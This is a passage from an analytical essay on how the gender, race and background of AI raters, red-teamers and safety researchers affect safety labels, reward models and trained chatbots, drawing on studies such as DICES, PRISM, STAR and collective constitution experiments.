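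More recent work supports a small but real effect of demographics. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) fitted multilevel models to eight datasets, including DICES-990 and the image ratings. Adding demographics improved the fit in six of them. On average, it reduced the unexplained variation in strictness between raters by 5.25%, so age, gender and ethnicity left most of the difference between strict and lenient raters unexplained.

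Group differences may be particularly hard to find in DICES-350. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographics gave a weaker signal there than in the other datasets it examined. But the paper's count of 43,050 ratings equals 350 conversations times 123 raters, so it apparently kept the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, and careless answers from them would weaken any signal.

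Demographics explain little about the ratings, but opinions might explain more. *Who and What?* (2026) tested many traits of people who rated comments for toxicity, and only two predicted the ratings in all three versions of the analysis: whether the rater was happy to see the comment, and whether the rater thought a website should remove it. Both questions are almost the same as asking whether the comment is toxic, so the answers don't explain where the rater's opinion came from.

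DICES and the image project recorded raters' demographics but not their views about how society should be ordered, which would be more informative. They therefore can't show whether white men with hierarchical views account for the lower scores. The closest evidence comes from a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, which Wan and colleagues describe. Raters who were more conservative and scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic, so whether they were stricter than other raters depended on the language they were rating.

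### Why a small average can hide a large gap

That last result points to a weakness in most of these statistics. Suppose two groups agree about 90 replies out of 100. The first group is 30 percentage points more likely to say "unsafe" on five of the other replies, and the second group is 30 points more likely to say it on the remaining five. The average gap is zero even though the groups disagree sharply about a tenth of the replies.

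Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, show that opposite gaps cancel in this way when researchers pool ratings from different comments. They developed a way to measure division within each comment before combining the results. Across four datasets, including both parts of DICES, gender and race consistently helped explain why raters split into opposing camps. Most DICES conversations didn't split raters this way, possibly because the chatbot had already learned to avoid the worst replies.

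The models that produce the small percentages mostly can't detect a gap of this kind. Hu and Collier's regression assumes that a trait has the same effect on every text. So does the formula above, which has a term for race and a term for the conversation but none for how the effect of race varies between conversations. Homan and colleagues mention that such a term is possible, but their main models don't include it and so treat the racial split over the lynching tree mostly as noise.

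Even a large gap between groups explains little of the variation in ratings of that item. In the lynching-tree conversation, whether a rater was Black or white accounts for about 11% of the variation in whether those 48 people said "unsafe", because many people in each group disagreed with their own majority. If one conversation in ten had a gap that wide and the rest had none, race would explain only about 1% of the variation overall. Race can therefore explain a tiny share of the variation across a dataset even when the choice of rater matters a great deal for many of its items.

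Rastogi and colleagues (2025) measured how common such items are in the image project by comparing small panels from one group with panels of everyone else. Of the 450 bias images, Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panels tended to pass. Women flagged 9 to 14 extra images in each of three categories, out of 1,000 images altogether. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the items in their datasets would wrongly pass as safe if raters from some cultural backgrounds were missing, although their groups are based on countries' values rather than race or gender. Researchers filled several of these datasets with borderline or provocative material, so such items are probably less common among everyday chatbot replies.

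The answer format can also make disagreements look larger than they are. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) converted ratings of offensiveness from a five-point scale to yes or no, which increased measured disagreement for about 60% of the comments. Often one person had chosen 2 and another 3, and the cutoff fell between them. DICES raters could answer only yes, no or unsure, so some of the people who disagreed about the lynching tree may have been closer in opinion than their answers suggest.

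### Offensive outputs and dangerous technologies

Rating an image is a different task from rating a technology. According to the 2024 paper, the question about personal harm asked raters how "harmful or offensive" they found the image, but an image can easily be one without the other. Wang and colleagues read the raters' comments and found that many were about disgust, sadness or fear. Some people called distorted faces disturbing, although a badly drawn face endangers nobody. Others objected to a picture of red paint over a sleeping man because it looked like blood.

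How offensive people find an AI output may not reflect how risky they think the technology is. Someone can find a picture revolting and still expect image generators to do society more good than harm, or fear that AI will take jobs or escape human control without ever having seen an offensive reply from a chatbot. A reply that gives accurate instructions for making a weapon may also offend no one. The DICES questions about helping someone do serious harm come closer to perceived risk, but they concern a single reply.

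The racial patterns show that judging the harm in an AI system's outputs is distinct from judging AI's risk to society. White raters gave the AI-generated images the lowest harm scores of any group and Black raters gave the highest or nearly the highest, much as in the hazard surveys of the 1990s. Yet in Pew's 2026 survey, white adults were the group most likely to expect AI to harm society. The comparison is rough because the image raters were not a random sample of Americans, but it doesn't support the idea that people who object most to a system's outputs are also the most worried about the technology. Women, however, both gave higher harm scores than men and were more pessimistic about AI.

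## From rater pools to trained models

The makeup of a rater pool can decide the label on a divisive AI output. But that label is one of thousands of training examples, and disagreement between groups of raters may or may not show up in the finished model.

### When a gap changes a label

Suppose 36% of group A and 70% of group B would call a reply unsafe, the rates among white and Black raters for the lynching-tree conversation in DICES. If each rater independently says "unsafe" with probability *p*, the chance that a majority of three will do so is

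$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

where the first term covers exactly two "unsafe" votes and the second covers three. The result is about 30% if all three raters come from group A and 78% if they all come from group B. In a mixed pool where group B makes up a share *w*, the expected share of "unsafe" votes is 0.36(1 − *w*) + 0.70*w*, which passes one half when *w* is about 41%.

| Group B's share of the pool | Expected "unsafe" votes | Chance that 3 raters label it unsafe | Chance that 101 raters label it unsafe |
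|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 30% | under 1% |
| 20% | 43% | 39% | 7% |
| 41% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 60% | 90% |
| 100% | 70% | 78% | over 99% |

Hiring more raters from the same pool makes the label more repeatable but not more neutral. Chance in which raters are picked affects a panel of 101 less than a panel of three, so the larger panel's label depends more on who is in the pool.

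Matching the pool to the population may not protect a minority's view either. About 60% of American adults are white and 12% are Black, and 64% of the conversation's other raters called the reply unsafe. With national proportions, the expected share of "unsafe" votes would be 48%, so a large panel would tend to label the reply safe. In the study's more evenly balanced pool, 59% called it unsafe. The rates come from small groups, so the true national figure could be above or below half, but a representative pool and a balanced pool can give opposite labels.

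If two groups of raters agree, the mix of raters doesn't affect the label. When 85% of each group would call a reply unsafe, a majority of three raters will label it unsafe 94% of the time, whichever group they come from. Even when the groups differ, the mix may not change a large panel's label. If 10% of one group and 25% of the other object to a reply, a large panel drawn from any mix of the two will nearly always label it safe. A modest gap, such as the usual one between women and men, therefore changes a large panel's label mainly on items that divide people almost evenly.

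### Choosing a model for other people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how the choice of raters affects which model everyone else receives. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what made a reply good and asked for some conversations about values or controversial subjects, where they expected disagreement.

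They then simulated a developer who lets a panel pick one model for the whole population. They repeatedly drew panels of 100 Americans, found the model each panel rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited other people. All-male panels tended to choose worse models for the population than representative panels did. All-white panels did slightly better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but left nonwhite people worse off. The population average can hide that loss because most of the population is white.

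Panel size mattered too, since smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited people poorly. But no panel could have picked a model that most people rated highest. When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others, it came top only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% we would expect if all four were equally good.

The simulation concerns a choice among finished models, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on each panel's ratings. Participants also chose what to talk about. Women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did, and Black participants discussed climate change less than white participants did. The questions they asked may explain some of the difference in which models they liked. In a training set, the makeup of the pool would affect the questions as well as the judgments.

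### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did train models on ratings from separate groups. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to questions about gender. The chatbot had no safety filter, so some answers were vile. Participants rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

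According to the abstract, men rated the answers "18% less toxic" than women did, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82. If 40% of women called an answer toxic, about 35% of men would. Race had no detectable effect on toxicity ratings, although Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness than white participants did.

The researchers then fine-tuned copies of seven language models on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Another AI model scored the results. The table shows the average differences across the seven models, all statistically significant.

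| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's ratings, minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Trained on liberals' ratings, minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Trained on white people's ratings, minus Black people's | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The gender gap persisted after training, but it was small. Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, about seven times the difference between using women's ratings and using men's. The gap would probably be even smaller for ordinary subjects, since these questions were all about gender.

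The racial result is harder to interpret. Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Raters who give most answers high marks may provide less information about which ones to imitate. Or the AI judge's standard for emotional awareness may have been closer to that of white and liberal raters, in which case the models trained on Black participants' ratings may have learned what those participants wanted. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the judge's ratings 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether Black raters would have agreed with them.

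### Whose opinions finished models express

Other researchers have looked for the groups that finished models resemble. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of 60 American demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the models were prompted to answer as a particular group. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned left, and the opinions of people over 65 were poorly represented. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

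It is better to look for raters' influence in a reward model than in a language model, because the opinions a language model expresses come from many stages of training. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) treats reward models as annotators because, in practice, their preferences control what a language model generates, even where those preferences match human judgment poorly.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined seven open reward models, most of them released in 2023. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a survey question, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with how people had answered. The models' agreement with the PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement varied more between models than between demographic groups.

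On American opinion polls, the models tended to match the same groups best. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups, where 1 means an identical ranking. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnic groups, which gives little reason to think that reward models consistently favour one ethnic group's opinions over another's.

The reward models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, which is surprising given that Santurkar and colleagues found left-leaning models. The method may be partly responsible. If a reward model gives all the answers nearly equal scores, the percentages come out nearly equal too, and the model will resemble whichever group is most evenly divided.

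Reward models' treatment of gender is even less consistent. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 of them on sentences about occupations. Six scored the versions about men higher, four scored the versions about women higher, and six showed no clear difference. The paper concludes that such differences depend largely on the individual training run rather than on the preference data. That may be right for this test, but on another one 12 of the 16 scored gender stereotypes higher and none favored the reverse. That consistency suggests a common cause, which could be the raters or the text that models learn from before raters are involved. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) points to the earlier text. Because a model's bias may come from the training run or from that text, it is weak evidence about who the raters were.

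### Alternatives to majority vote

Developers can keep the same raters and combine their answers differently. Ali and colleagues compared five methods by how much each reduced toxicity after training:

| Method | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only items on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

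In this experiment, how the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whether women or men supplied them. The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084, more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

Some of that may be due to the amount of data. Raters disagreed on 85% of the 1,761 items, so requiring full agreement would leave only about 260. The amount of data can't easily explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both give at most one rating per item, although three raters who choose 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale have an average but no majority. Lower toxicity also doesn't prove that a method represents minority views better, because a model could become more polite and still ignore them.

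#### Reporting each group's score

A developer could record that 36% of group A and 70% of group B called a reply unsafe, and leave the decision to someone who can see both numbers. This keeps information that a single label would lose, but it requires enough raters in every group.

Someone still has to set a rule for acting on the scores. Suppose a developer blocks any reply that a majority of raters in any group call unsafe. If 40% of people in each of five groups would call a reply unsafe, and the developer samples 25 raters from each, there is about a 57% chance that a majority in at least one sample will call it unsafe. The rule would protect minorities, but it would also block many replies that most people in every group consider safe.

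#### Choosing a jury

A developer can instead choose which raters count. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) drew 145 of the 1,394 raters in the PRISM data by lottery, with quotas to match American adults on gender, ethnicity, age, education, religion, employment and marital status. They trained one model on this panel's preferences, another on all the raters' preferences, and a third on all the raters' preferences with each rater weighted by their chance of being drawn.

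An AI judge ranked the models' answers by how well they followed 75 rules that a panel of Americans had helped to write for an earlier project. The jury-trained model won 61.8% of comparisons against the model trained on everyone, while the weighted model won only 52.0%.

The researchers credit demographic representation, but the size of the jury's advantage suggests that something else contributed. They prove that weighting raters by their chance of selection gives the same training objective, on average, as drawing a jury, so if representation were the whole explanation, the two methods should have worked about equally well. This particular jury may have been unusually good, or the difference may come from training on a small dataset. The jury supplied 5,737 comparisons, against 57,750 for the full pool, and all the models were trained for the same number of steps, so each of the jury's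 comparisons was used about 20 times. When the researchers shortened the jury model's training to allow for this, the ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank modestly. A model trained on 145 raters drawn without quotas would be a better check, but the main comparison of five models did not include one.

The 52% result is probably the better guide to the effect of demographic weighting, and it is barely above chance. The jury had the demographic proportions of the United States, but only 56 of its members were in the country.

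The method also has practical limits. This jury used a tenth of the available data, and developers can't select a jury unless they record raters' demographics, which few preference datasets include. A proportional jury may still outvote a minority, as in the lynching-tree calculation. Someone has to decide whether the people most affected by a harm should have more than a proportional share of seats.

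#### Training for plural views

A developer can also keep the groups' preferences separate by training a reward model for each group. In the earlier example about stopping an antidepressant, a single reward model trained equally on two groups put the cautious answer ahead by 0.41. Separate models would put it ahead by 1.39 for the group in which 80% preferred it and behind by 0.41 for the group in which 40% did.

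*PAFO* (2026) builds such models in two steps. It starts with a reward model trained on mixed data. Because that model tends to learn the majority's preferences, the method then continues training a copy on the minority's data alone. This requires a group label for every example, and dividing people into more groups leaves less data for each.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several other designs. Some learn a mixture of preference patterns without knowing which group each rater belongs to, and others try to reproduce how often people give each answer. According to the survey, no design can recover options that the raters never saw or correct for an unrepresentative pool, and models built around explicit groups can amplify stereotypes. Amplifying stereotypes is a serious risk when most disagreement is within groups, as it was in the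 study by Ali and colleagues, where women agreed with each other about as much as men did, and neither group agreed closely.

Plural training also leaves the developer to decide later whose judgment to follow. When an unknown user asks about the antidepressant, the system has two scores but can give only one answer. It could guess the user's group, ask what the user wants, or describe both options, but for a dangerous request the developer still needs a single policy.

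### AI feedback and written rules

In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A language model then compares two answers, following an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices replace human ones in the training data. In the version described below, people still compared answers for helpfulness, and AI feedback covered only harmlessness.

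This moves much of the judgment about danger from raters to the people who write the rules. If they leave a danger out of the constitution, the omission can affect every comparison, while a rater's oversight affects only the items that rater sees. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a small number of developers have mainly set AI models' values, with little opportunity for public input.

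An AI model applying the rules still has to decide what "respectful" means. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' labels for offensive content with those of human annotators and found that the models matched some demographic groups better than others. On one dataset, the groups they matched best differed from model to model. Replacing raters with AI therefore doesn't make the labels neutral, and changing the AI judge may change whose views the labels resemble.

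#### A constitution written by the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They could not match it on race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them.

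The organisers removed duplicates and unusable suggestions, which left 275 statements. They sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.475. The cutoff was 0.723, so that statement would fail even though 72.5% of all participants supported it, if the groups were equal in size. This prevents a majority from imposing a rule that a large minority opposes, but it can also exclude a protection that matters mainly to one group.

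About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed about equally well in language and mathematics. The one with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability and gender. People who compared the two saw little difference in helpfulness. Their harm scores were 22 Elo points apart, so the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's rules explained the evidence, while the other declined to answer.

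Written rules can therefore change a model's behaviour. The organisers produced one constitution from everyone's votes, so the experiment can't show whether women and men, or Black and white Americans, would have written different rules.

#### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tests the document against the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. Participants didn't read the Model Spec itself.

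An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI probably counted agreement pair by pair, in which case random rankings would match half the time. The AI model had also learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

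Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some written by people and some by an AI system. OpenAI adopted some of them, deferred others and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or impractical. It was less willing to change the higher-ranking rules. Its internal reviewers also considered risks that a participant looking at one answer might not see, such as large-scale political manipulation. The public's rankings influenced the rules, but OpenAI's staff decided which changes to accept. They did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

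## Records of who does the judging

Researchers who build datasets such as DICES usually record each rater's gender, age and ethnicity. AI companies rarely publish these details about the people who rate and test their commercial models. The most detailed public figures come from two small voluntary surveys published in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports one of them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, reports the other, which covered people Anthropic had paid to red-team its models.

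| | OpenAI's raters | Anthropic's red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 19 | 115 |
| Women | 44% | 52% |
| White | 32% | 82% |
| Black | 11% | 9% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% |
| College degree | 89% | 64% |

Neither group was mostly men, unlike the AI experts in Pew's survey.

### Preference raters

OpenAI found its raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Only 19 replied, so each person changes a percentage by more than five points. Of the 18 who seem to have given a nationality, four were Filipino, four were Bangladeshi and three were American. Differences between groups of Americans may therefore be a poor guide to this pool.

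Two years earlier, OpenAI had surveyed 21 of the raters who worked on *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and they were more likely to be white and American than those in the later survey. If the respondents were typical, the makeup of OpenAI's rater pool changed greatly in two years, so neither survey is a good guide to the raters it uses now.

How OpenAI chose its raters may have mattered more than their backgrounds. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked AI responses, and the company favoured those who agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. A candidate who flagged every text the researchers flagged, plus another 30 of every 100 texts, would have agreed with them only 70% of the time. A test like this tends to exclude people with an unusually strong or weak sense of danger. The raters who passed may have judged sensitive text much as OpenAI's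 staff did, even though most came from other countries.

Raters also had limited freedom to act on their worries. While they labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise offensive speech about many different groups, but said it could not legally hire contractors based on demographic criteria. Instead, it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. A confident outsider could give the same answer as someone with direct experience.

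Developers later disclosed little about who their raters were. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard of what AI developers make public, offered one point for naming the countries where data workers were based and another for disclosing their wages. Both points applied to red-teaming as well as annotation. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), of the developers that acknowledged using outside data workers, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid them. A developer could earn the point for geography without disclosing its raters' gender or race.

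Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had changed many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. But training data was still among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

CWA, an American trade union, published a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, and 25% relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the effective rate to about $13.60 an hour. A union may be more likely to reach workers with complaints, so these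 figures may not be typical.

Other estimates are far lower. UCLA Anderson Review describes a letter in which legislators cited a median wage of $1.77 an hour on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks. But Anthropic recruited most of its red-teamers there in 2022 and, by its own estimate, paid them at least $15 an hour. The typical wage on a website is therefore a poor guide to what a particular AI developer pays there.

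Pay could influence judgments of danger by changing who takes the job. In the 1994 hazard survey, the white men who gave the lowest risk ratings had higher incomes than other respondents, so workers with money problems might see more danger than the public does. This is a guess based on a survey about nuclear waste and pesticides, and people also take the work for other reasons, such as being able to do it from home.

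Some developers now want smaller, better datasets rather than as many labels as possible, which gives them a reason to hire specialists. The earlier evidence doesn't show whether specialists would be more or less cautious than ordinary raters. Toxicologists saw less risk in chemicals than the public did, but the trust-and-safety experts in DICES were stricter than ordinary raters.

### Red-teamers

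Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States for its 2022 project, and 115 of them answered the demographic survey. Ganguli and colleagues considered white people only slightly overrepresented, because the Census Bureau counted 75.8% of the population as white. But that figure includes many Hispanic Americans, and only one of the 115 respondents chose "Hispanic". Respondents seem to have each picked one category, so some Hispanic testers may have chosen "white".

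The survey also counts each respondent equally, although some testers did far more work than others. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts to provoke a harmful response, an average of more than 600 each. Because 209 testers didn't answer the survey, its results are consistent with all 50 being men or all 50 being women. Anthropic collected the answers anonymously, so Ganguli and colleagues couldn't test whether women and men looked for different problems or succeeded at different rates.

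These testers chose their own subjects, and Anthropic encouraged them to stay within their tolerance for upsetting material. This protects testers, but subjects that most of them find distressing may get less attention.

They also acted as preference raters, picking the more harmful of two responses at each turn of a conversation without being given a definition of "harmful". Anthropic used a large share of these choices to train a model that scored how harmless a response was. A few dozen people therefore strongly influenced which dangers Anthropic examined and what its model learned to treat as harm.

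Later records are no more complete. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) note that very few red-teaming reports give the demographics of the people who judged the results. In the earlier projects they reviewed, most testers were white and men often outnumbered women, though slightly more women than men answered Anthropic's survey.

Red-teamers also vary in experience. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with those who did. They included company staff, outside contractors, engineers and product managers, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. A newcomer and a veteran may find different faults whatever their gender, and a table of demographics would not show this difference.

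### Matching testers to the groups under attack

STAR, a Google DeepMind project, provides the best evidence on whether a tester's identity affects the result. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying in each one to make it break a particular safety rule. If the rule was about hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group, defined by gender, race or both, for the chatbot to target. The researchers planned for members of that group to conduct half of these conversations and non-members the other half.

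Other people then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule. Members of the targeted group alone judged 59% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, outsiders alone judged 24%, and a mix of the two judged the remaining 17%.

Members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders said so in 41%. If judgments follow a bell curve, the gap is about 0.23 standard deviations, similar in size to many gender gaps in hazard surveys. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

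The combined figures for the two rules are less reliable. Weidinger and colleagues report 45% for members of the targeted group, but for outsiders they report 39% in a table and 30% in the text. Neither figure for outsiders is consistent with a rate of 41% on each rule separately.

STAR comes closer than the image study by Wang and colleagues to testing whether people react more strongly to attacks on their own group, because its researchers compared members of the targeted group with non-members. White men were among the targets, so a white man could be in the targeted group in one conversation and outside it in another. The hate-speech result therefore suggests that people notice more harm when their own group is the target, not just that women or Black raters are stricter in general. But most conversations had only one kind of judge, so some of the gap could come from differences between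 the conversations.

The two kinds of judge also seemed to object to different things. Weidinger and colleagues read a random sample of explanations and found that members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. If this pattern is real, asking outsiders to be stricter wouldn't make them flag the same conversations as members of the group.

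Rastogi and colleagues also report that, when explaining their ratings in the Google image project, white women mentioned a wider range of problems than Black or East Asian women did, including stereotypes about nationalities and jobs. This is weak evidence, because raters commented on only 8.4% of their ratings and the researchers used a language model to summarise the comments.

The identity of STAR's testers made no significant difference to how often they got the chatbot to break a rule. The choice of testers may still matter. Testers had instructions on which rule and which group to target, so the study couldn't show whether people from different backgrounds would think of different dangers by themselves.

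Instructions can have a large effect on what testers look for. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of conversations from three projects by subject. About 25% of the STAR sample fell into a cluster about gender and racial bias, compared with 4% of the sample from Anthropic's 2022 project and 1% of the sample from a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON. The projects also used different chatbots and testers, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Testers with different experiences might help most with dangers that nobody has thought of, since a company can't ask for tests of those the way it can for racial bias.

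Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied how experience of discrimination can help people test language models. They recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended regional universities, which many Koreans look down on, to test models for prejudice against people like themselves. Participants drew on discrimination they had faced to decide how to test the models. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that participants found more prejudice than other testers would have.

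Participants in Kim and colleagues' study reported that the testing caused them stress and negative thoughts about their own group, although many also felt that they were protecting others. To avoid causing further harm, the researchers turned away seven applicants who had symptoms associated with trauma. This was sensible, but it may have excluded some of the people whom the prejudice has hurt most.

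Suitable testers can also be hard to find. Weidinger and colleagues tried to recruit evenly across gender and race but fell short of their targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men.

### Safety teams

The leading AI laboratories don't publish the gender or race of the people on their safety teams. Surveys of the wider field give some indication, but many people in the field work outside these laboratories and have no say over a company's thresholds.

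*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 people who research how to make AI systems behave as intended. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one. At MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the ratio was four to one among participants in the winter of 2023–24 and twelve to one among mentors.

Women made up about 18% of the applicants for that winter's programme and 20% of the participants, so the selection process doesn't explain the shortage of women. Women's share of applicants rose to about 28% for the following summer's programme. The next generation of safety researchers may therefore include more women, but two rounds of applications are too few to establish a trend.

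Most applicants were men, even though women tend to worry more about AI. Who applies probably depends less on worry than on other factors, such as having studied computer science or knowing someone in the field.

A ratio for the whole field is weak evidence about a particular team. A team of ten drawn at random from a field that is 90% men would have no women about 35% of the time and three or more about 7% of the time. Companies don't hire at random, so real teams may vary even more.

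There is less information about race. Of the experts who answered Pew's 2024 survey, 50% were Asian, 32% white, 5% Hispanic and 2% Black, and 74% of the whole sample were men. If the share of men was the same in each racial group, white men were only about a quarter of the experts, and the white male effect would apply directly only to them, even if it holds among specialists. Asian men would then be the larger group, and Asian men in the older surveys also gave low ratings to some risks.

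Pew's sample is a poor substitute for staff records. Two-thirds of the experts worked at universities and only 21% at private companies. Only 12% of the people on Pew's list completed the survey. McClain and colleagues say they didn't design the study to estimate the demographics of the AI workforce.

Records of what safety researchers work on may be more useful than their demographics for predicting which dangers they will miss. According to the discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the largest share of full-time staff at technical safety organisations do empirical work on problems such as aligning language models and preventing jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. A team with equal numbers of women and men could still neglect job losses or privacy if nobody was assigned to study them.

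### Whose views AI designers consider

Pew also asked the experts and the public how well the people who design AI take account of different groups' experiences and views. The table shows the percentage who answered "very well" or "somewhat well".

| Whose views | All experts | Men among experts | Women among experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 73% | 86% | 42% |
| Women | 44% | 50% | 27% | 27% |
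| White adults | 73% | 72% | 84% | 40% |
| Asian adults | 50% | 52% | 47% | 25% |
| Black adults | 27% | 30% | 17% | 19% |
| Hispanic adults | 25% | 29% | 15% | 17% |

Experts and the public ranked the groups in much the same order, but about four in ten members of the public chose "not sure" for each group, compared with about one in six experts.

Among the women experts, the share who said that designers consider men's views well was 59 percentage points higher than the share who said the same of women's views. Among the men, the gap was 23 points. Because most of the experts were men, the overall gap, 31 points, is closer to the men's figure. If half the experts had been women, and men and women had each answered as they did, about 80% would have said that designers consider men's views well and 39% would have said so of women's, a gap of 41 points.

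These answers measure what people believe about representation. They don't show how many women or Black people design AI, or how much influence they have. Designers can learn about other groups from surveys and raters, and they can ignore the concerns of their own group. Most of the experts worked at universities, so many were probably judging companies from the outside.

The answers about Asian adults show how far such beliefs can differ from a headcount. Asian people made up 50% of Pew's sample and white people 32%, yet only half the experts thought designers considered Asian adults' views well, while 73% thought they considered white adults' views well. Some experts may have thought that Asian staff had less power than their numbers suggest, or that the data and the customers were mostly white. To measure representation directly, a company would have to count its staff and raters and check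 how often its decisions about harmful outputs matched each group's judgments.

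## Arguments about whether the makeup of these groups should change

Even a complete headcount wouldn't settle whether AI companies should change who judges risk. People who want a change give four main reasons: varied judges make fewer shared errors, people who bear a harm notice it sooner, people put at risk should have a say, and a narrow group has decided which harms count as safety issues. Any of these could be right even if the others are wrong. Some are stronger reasons for hiring people with different training or experience than for hiring people of a different gender or race.

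### The accuracy argument

When people pool their estimates, their errors partly cancel out. Errors cancel less when everyone errs in the same direction, as people with similar backgrounds may tend to do. So a company should estimate risks better if the people judging them come from more varied backgrounds, as long as the newcomers are about as accurate as everyone else.

An algebraic identity makes the point about pooling exact. If *n* people give estimates *s*, their average is *c* and the true value is *θ*, then

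$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

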